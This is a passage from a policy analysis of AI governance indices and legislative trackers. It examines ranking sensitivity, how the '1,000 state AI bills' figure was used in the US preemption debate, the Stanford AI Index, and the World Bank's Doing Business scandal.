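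Small errors change a country's rank most where scores are close together. In the first edition, Georgia ranked 60th of 138 countries with a score of 17.83, so the 78 countries below it were all within a range of less than 18 points, on average less than a quarter of a point apart.

Changes in a country's rank between editions can be hard to interpret. 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* (2026) reports that Nigeria climbed 42 places to 38th. Nigeria may have improved a great deal, but the center also revised its measurement framework between the two editions, and a different expert may have done the scoring. The center could separate these effects by rescoring the older evidence under the new rules, or by comparing only the indicators that appear in both editions.

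Index builders can find out how fragile their ranks are with a sensitivity test:

1. Change the codes at random, using error rates from a reliability test.
2. Fill each gap with a different plausible value.
3. Draw new weights from a range that reasonable people might defend.
4. Choose at random between an ordinary average and a geometric mean.
5. Calculate the ranks, repeat several thousand times, and publish the range of places that each country occupied.

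This comparison of countries A and B uses only steps 3 and 4, with the weight on stated commitments varying evenly between 30 and 70 percent. A ranks first in about 68 percent of the runs that use an ordinary average and 23 percent of those that use a geometric mean. If each method supplies half the runs, A ranks first about 45 percent of the time, so we can't tell from the data which country ranks higher.

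The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits the Global Innovation Index in a similar way, by varying the estimates for missing data, the weights and the type of average. WIPO (2025) reports that every published rank lay within the range covering 90 percent of the simulated results. This is reassuring, since it means no country's rank results from an unusual choice of weights. It doesn't show that countries with adjacent ranks differ, because a country ranked 20th would also pass if its range ran from 15th to 26th. The simulation also tests only the choices made in building the index, not errors in the data. Much of the data on AI policy consists of judgments about texts, so a test that left out coding errors would make ranks look more certain than they are.

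*Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces an index of companies and other AI producers, with four equally weighted pillars, and tests how sensitive its results are to choices such as this weighting.

### One score or several

A single score is useful because few people will read 80 indicators for 54 countries, and those who do will combine them somehow, often by giving most weight to whatever they noticed first. A published formula at least lets others see the trade-offs and object to them. A total is also less affected by random coding errors than any one of its parts, which helps researchers studying, for example, whether richer countries regulate AI more.

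A total score is nearly useless for deciding what a country should do next. Totals of 55 for country A and 50 for country B don't show that A needs to turn its promises into law, while B may need to improve both its promises and its laws. A total that counts strategies and laws equally also gives governments a reason to write another strategy.

Some publishers look for a compromise. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford University, compares up to 36 countries on 42 indicators and lets readers set the weights themselves. A government can pick weights that raise its score, but anyone else can check how the results change under different weights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) rates countries on 12 metrics and groups them into tiers. Tiers avoid suggesting that 38th place is better than 39th, although countries on either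 side of a boundary may still be almost identical.

For AI safety, a short profile seems the better choice, with separate scores for stated commitments, binding law, enforcement powers and actual checks, and a range around each. Readers can still rank some countries without any weights. If a third country scored 95 on stated commitments and 60 on binding law, it would beat both A and B under every rule in the table, while A and B would remain unranked against each other. The profile has to be short because a country is less likely to lead another on every measure as measures are added. If the measures were unrelated, one country in a pair would lead on every measure half the time with two measures, one time in eight with four, and less than one time in a hundred with eight. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, so more pairs would be comparable, but a profile with dozens of measures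 would still leave almost every pair unranked.

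## How tracker figures have been used in policy debate

Most people who encounter an AI policy tracker see only one number from it, in a speech or headline. In the United States, that number has usually been "more than 1,000 state AI bills". Since 2025, supporters of federal preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws, have cited it as proof that companies face many conflicting rules.

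### From a bill count to an executive order

Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024) reported a count by BSA, a software industry group, of 407 AI-related state bills by 7 February 2024, up from 67 a year earlier. Nearly half of the 407 bills concerned deepfakes.

*1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) brought the figure of 1,000 bills into the preemption debate in May 2025. It urged Congress to act, saying that legislators had introduced that many AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day. The article doesn't name a tracker. MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for clients, is a plausible source because it had counted 1,136 state bills by November, but Frazier and Thierer's total also included some federal bills.

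They qualified the number by calling the bills "AI-related" and conceding that not all would pass, and they praised some that fund studies or promote AI. They also claimed that most of the bills would regulate AI in some way. That month, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, published by the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, repeated the figure and kept the word "related". The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, according to the Center for American Progress.

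Lawyers and officials soon dropped the qualifications. A week after the Senate vote, the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) referred to more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills". In December, President Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considers harmful. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justified the order partly on the ground that legislatures had introduced over 1,000 different bills, "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements", although a bill creates no rule until a state enacts it.

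At the signing of the order, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that over 1,000 bills "to regulate AI" were going through legislatures and that over 100 had passed. Tech Policy Press, which calls the claim "much repeated but disputed", found it in a draft of the order but not in the final version. The Missoula Current described the bills as "pending", which was partly right. Most states run two-year sessions and can carry bills over, but by then most legislatures had finished for the year and many of the bills were dead.

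The figure was therefore part of the official case for a policy, but nobody has shown that it changed that policy. The one recorded vote on the moratorium was overwhelmingly against it while the figure was circulating widely, and the administration had other reasons for wanting a national standard.

### What the trackers counted

Five trackers give very different totals for 2025. The figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers, come from S&P Global and ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) includes those from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab and IAPP. The rest come from MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) by Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

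| Tracker | Bills in 2025 | Became law | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures | about 1,370 | about 100 | Bills to 10 July |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | 21 November |
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | 1,065 | 219 | 11 August |
| New York University | not given | 159 | Whole year |
| IAPP | 56 | 6 | July |

IAPP's total is so low because it lists only bills that apply to private organizations across all sectors. MultiState's definition, at the other extreme, combines the interests of hundreds of clients, so it includes bills on study committees, funding to attract AI investment, self-driving cars and facial recognition, as well as "right to compute" bills, which protect the use of computing from regulation. A law limiting AI regulation therefore adds as much to MultiState's total as a new restriction does.

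MultiState's count is the most useful of the five because its staff also sorted the 136 new laws:

| What the law does | Laws |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 |
| Sets rules only for government's own use of AI | 19 |
| Contains no mandates, such as a law creating a task force | 26 |
| Sets duties on private developers or deployers | 26 |

Deployers are organizations that use AI in their work. MultiState lists only ten of the last 26 laws under developers, and several of those are a loose fit. An Oregon law bars nonhumans from using the title of nurse. A California law prevents companies from arguing in court that their AI caused the harm autonomously, which affects liability but doesn't require developers to do anything specific. Only one of the ten, California's Senate Bill 53, requires the builders of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. New York enacted a similar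 law in December, after MultiState published its list.

About 12 percent of the bills therefore became law (MultiState gives 10 percent, apparently by mistake), and fewer than 1 percent became laws with duties for developers. The total of 1,136 is also somewhat inflated. In some legislatures, including New York's, each chamber introduces its own copy of a bill, called a companion bill. MultiState counted New York's copies separately among the bills introduced but together among the laws. If more than 136 of the 1,136 bills were second copies, there were fewer than 1,000 "different" bills, to use the White House fact sheet's word.

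### Errors in the rebuttals

Critics of preemption also made mistakes when they used the trackers to answer the claim. Winters and Weiland, writing for the Consumer Federation of America before a House hearing in September 2025, pointed out that governors had signed only 219 of Vanderbilt's 1,065 bills. That is 21 percent, which is not "very few" given MultiState's estimate that less than 15 percent of all state bills become law.

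They also noted that California ranked only 12th for AI bills signed. But Vanderbilt had last updated its database on 11 August, and California's governor signs most of the year's bills in September and October. By November, California had enacted eight of the 26 laws that MultiState listed as having private-sector duties, more than any other state, and five of the ten it listed under developers.

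In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) answered a newer version of the claim, in which Sacks spoke of 1,200 bills introduced in 2026 and 50 states going in 50 directions. Hayden examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, from 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers. This is the best evidence against "50 directions". But Hayden also ridiculed a patchwork of "1,200" laws, although Sacks had said bills, and described MultiState's 26 laws as regulating AI companies, although they include a Texas law requiring health practitioners to check AI-generated information before adding it to a patient's record.

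The case for preemption doesn't depend on there being 1,000 bills, since one law in a large state can affect a developer everywhere. Frazier and Thierer's better argument was that several states might require audits against different standards, and a company would then need a different auditor for each. The cost would burden small companies most.

Testing the argument would require counting conflicts between laws, which none of these trackers does. Provisions would have to be coded by who must act and what they must do. For example, New York's law gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's normally allows 15 days. A company has to file twice, but it can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Two laws that required contradictory disclosures would be a much stronger reason for Congress to step in.

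### More bills, fewer laws

In March 2026 the Free State Foundation (2026) was still citing the more than 1,000 AI bills from the 2025 sessions, as evidence of earlier momentum. It said the 2026 bills showed a remarkable volume of regulatory interest, although it added that they cover a wide range of targets. In June the reporter Alexandra Kelley (2026) described a bipartisan House draft in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft met sharp criticism from both parties, and quoted the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, as saying that states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025.

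Enactments, by contrast, fell. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29. He suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some states, but he found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake.

Part of the drop is due to the legislative calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and Winters and Weiland list three of those four among the leaders in AI laws signed in 2025. A fair comparison would use only states that met in both 2025 and 2026, or compare 2026 with 2024. Until someone does that, the idea that the December order had a chilling effect remains a reasonable guess.

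On 1 December 2026 the technology trade association CCIA (2026) again called for a consistent national approach. It observed that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation, then warned about "new state regulations", again treating bills as if they were rules. Its strongest example was an enacted law in Illinois, which now requires independent audits of some large frontier developers. Neither California nor New York required these in 2025. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a different majority will decide in 2027 whether such laws survive.

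### 82,967 federal bills

A count of AI bills in Congress reveals little about how many become law. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* checked the legal status of entries in its dataset by scanning the official status records of 82,967 federal bills, from the Congress that began in 2015 to the present one. Of these, 558 had AI titles, and 14 of those became law.

| | Bills | Became law | Share |
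|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, AI in the title, since 2015 | 558 | 14 | 2.5% |
| State, AI-related, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |

State bills become law at nearly five times the federal rate, so the same number of bills would mean very different amounts of law. The 558 federal bills don't show that Congress has regulated AI heavily. The federal count also includes repeats, because a failed bill often returns in the next Congress under a new number.

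The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because matching titles is a much narrower test than MultiState's. Title matching could miss AI sections inside larger acts, where Congress often puts them. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, became law inside the defense authorization act for 2021. The present Congress could also still pass a few more of the 558 before it ends in January 2027.

Both sides of the preemption debate can cite the count of 14 laws. Supporters of state laws can argue that states had to act because Congress rarely does, and supporters of preemption can reply that this is why Congress has to write a national standard. The scan doesn't support one position over the other, since it doesn't show what the 14 laws do.

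### The Stanford AI Index

Stanford University's annual AI Index is probably the most quoted source on AI legislation worldwide. For the editions up to 2025, its staff searched the websites of national legislatures for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted each law containing the phrase. The 2023 edition's examples of 2022 laws include one that set up a Philippine commission to review the education system. The count is therefore closer to the number of laws that mention AI than to the number that regulate it.

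The number of countries searched for the index has also changed, from 127 for the 2023 edition to 128 for 2024 and 114 for 2025. The 2025 edition reported 204 laws in 39 countries since 2016. According to Schwab and colleagues, the 2026 edition counts only bills passed by G20 states. This leaves out nine of the twenty jurisdictions in their study, including Kenya and Nigeria, which they describe as drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. A reader who compares totals from two editions without checking their coverage could mistake a smaller search for a slowdown in lawmaking.

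The index's other well-known figure, the number of mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, rose 21.3 percent across 75 countries, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The 2025 edition lists this rise among its main findings, under a heading about governments stepping up on AI with regulation and investment, and people who quote the list tend to repeat the heading. But the count also includes mentions by legislators who argue against regulating AI, and parliaments that publish complete, searchable records will show more mentions than those that don't.

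The index reported 131 AI-related laws in American states in 2024, while MultiState counted 99. Both could be right, because both define "AI-related" loosely, but a writer could make state lawmaking that year look about a third busier just by switching sources.

Schwab and colleagues use the index well. They cite it as evidence that legislative activity is growing, state which countries it covers, and collect their own data on what the laws require. The mentions figure is also a decent measure of attention, because changes in record-keeping alone could not explain a ninefold rise since 2016.

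### Doing Business

The best-documented case of a ranking distorting policy is from outside AI, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports. From 2003, they measured how easily a standard, hypothetical company could do things like start up, get a building permit and pay taxes, mostly by asking local lawyers and officials about the rules. Later editions ranked 190 economies.

Governments set out to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2012 President Putin decreed that Russia should rise from 120th to 20th by 2018, and it reached 28th in the 2020 edition. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank measured only Delhi and Mumbai in India, so a reform there could raise the whole country's rank without helping businesses anywhere else. Some reforms, such as quicker registration, were real improvements even when governments made them to raise their rank.

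But changes in rank did not reliably show how much a country had reformed. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, of the Center for Global Development, recalculated the scores with a constant method and found that changes in the Bank's methods explained most of India's rise up to then. The official rules also did not reliably show what companies experienced. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared official permit times with the times companies reported in surveys and found almost no relationship.

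The data themselves then proved unreliable. The Bank paused the reports in August 2020 after finding irregularities affecting four countries, and published corrections that December:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership, while the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. They named Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, as one source of the pressure. She rejected the findings, and the International Monetary Fund, which she now heads, kept her in her post. The Bank released the investigators' report and announced the end of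 *Doing Business* on the same day.

The ranking was easy to corrupt because the Bank's owners were the governments it ranked, and because countries in the middle of the table were so close together that changing answers on three of the ten topics moved China seven places. Some AI indices have equally crowded tables, and an index whose publisher depends on governments for money or data has the same conflict of interest. No comparable tampering has come to light in an AI index, and the stakes have been lower because few investors or voters follow AI governance rankings.

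### Whether rankings change what governments do

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have done the best-known research on how rankings put pressure on governments. *Politics by Number* (2015) examines the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. The report covered more countries each year, so they could compare governments already in it with those not yet included. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and those on its watch list were more likely still.

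That supports the idea that grading alone creates pressure, but the United States can cut some aid to countries in the lowest tier, so part of the pressure may have been financial. The outcome was also a new criminal law, and passing a law doesn't mean that police enforced it or that trafficking fell.

Kelley and Simmons later studied *Doing Business* itself with Rush Doshi. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), they found that states responded to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganized their bureaucracies to do better. In an experiment, the ranking affected how American portfolio managers viewed a country even when it added no information. A case study of India found that ministries worked for years to raise the country's position. A ranking can therefore influence governments even when its numbers are weak, which makes its errors more serious.

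Pressure to score well does less damage when the indicator measures the goal itself. Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver (2019) studied the Aid Transparency Index, which grades aid agencies on how much they publish about their spending. Agencies became more open after the index began to cover them, largely because their own staff cared about professional standards and their peers' opinion. An agency can hardly raise its score on such an index without publishing something. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an indicator of whether a government publishes its model test results. A government can much more easily earn a point for having an AI strategy without changing anything.

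Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on an AI index. The AGILE Index grew from 14 countries to 40, so researchers could check whether the new countries changed their laws after they were added. But its staff didn't choose them at random, and there are only a few years of AI lawmaking to study.

### What trackers have helped with

The misleading number in the preemption debate came from trackers, but a consumer group and a family policy think tank both used trackers to show that few of the bills had become rules for companies. Without a public list of bills, readers would have had no independent way to check the claim.

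There is also good evidence that governments copy one another's AI provisions. The ACLU (2026), working with Brown University, analyzed 1,804 American AI bills and found that they often borrow language from one another. According to IAPP, a Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text on frontier models. Babwah Brennen found that most of the 14 chatbot laws enacted in the first half of 2026 build on two laws from California and New York, and that Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from those states' frontier laws. Taking only that part suggests that someone had compared the texts.

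The role of inventories in this copying is mostly supposition. A legislator's aide could have found California's chatbot law in a tracker, a newspaper or an email from a campaign group. Frazier and Thierer mention another route, a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that coordinated bills on AI discrimination. The OECD built its policy toolkit to help governments find examples to adapt, but that doesn't show that governments used it that way. Drafting notes or interviews with legislative staff could settle the question with little effort.

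Trackers can also expose gaps. Babwah Brennen's review showed that broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly collapsed in 2026, with Colorado scaling back its law, while narrower consumer protections spread. Reporting only the total of 109 laws would have hidden both trends. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no evaluation body can act on its results, which gives legislators a specific problem to fix, but the study came out in August 2026, too recently to trace any law to it.

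The clearest case of negotiators working from a common record is the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. In 2023 the OECD surveyed G7 members on the risks and opportunities of generative AI and published a summary of their answers. That September, G7 ministers drew on the summary to list shared priorities in their statement, and weeks later the G7 published its guiding principles and code of conduct. The summary's use in the talks is documented, but it was a one-time survey of seven governments, and the negotiators might have agreed without it.

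### Replies from tracker makers

MultiState came closest to answering the 1,000-bills claim. In November 2025 its staff put the total "into context" by quoting their broad definition of an AI-related bill, warning that most bills fail, and separating out the laws that impose duties on the private sector. They didn't name anyone who had misused the figure, perhaps because MultiState sells tracking to companies and lobbyists with differing views. IAPP explains that its tracker omits some bills, including many impactful sectoral ones, so anyone who cites its count of 56 as the total number of serious AI bills is ignoring a published warning.

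In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, publicly apologized to Chile, whose rank in the Bank's *Doing Business* report had swung up and down with changes of method that he feared had a political motive. He later withdrew the suggestion of political manipulation. The Bank replaced *Doing Business* with Business Ready, first published in 2024. For the new report, the Bank surveys companies as well as experts, publishes the underlying data, and gives separate scores for regulations, public services and efficiency in practice, without an overall rank.

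Few trackers need a change that drastic. Most misquotation starts with a headline total, which the publisher can reword. MultiState could have said in its opening sentence that states introduced 1,136 AI-related bills, enacted 136, and placed duties on AI developers in at most ten of those. Politicians could still quote only the first number, but reporters checking the quotation would find the other two beside it.
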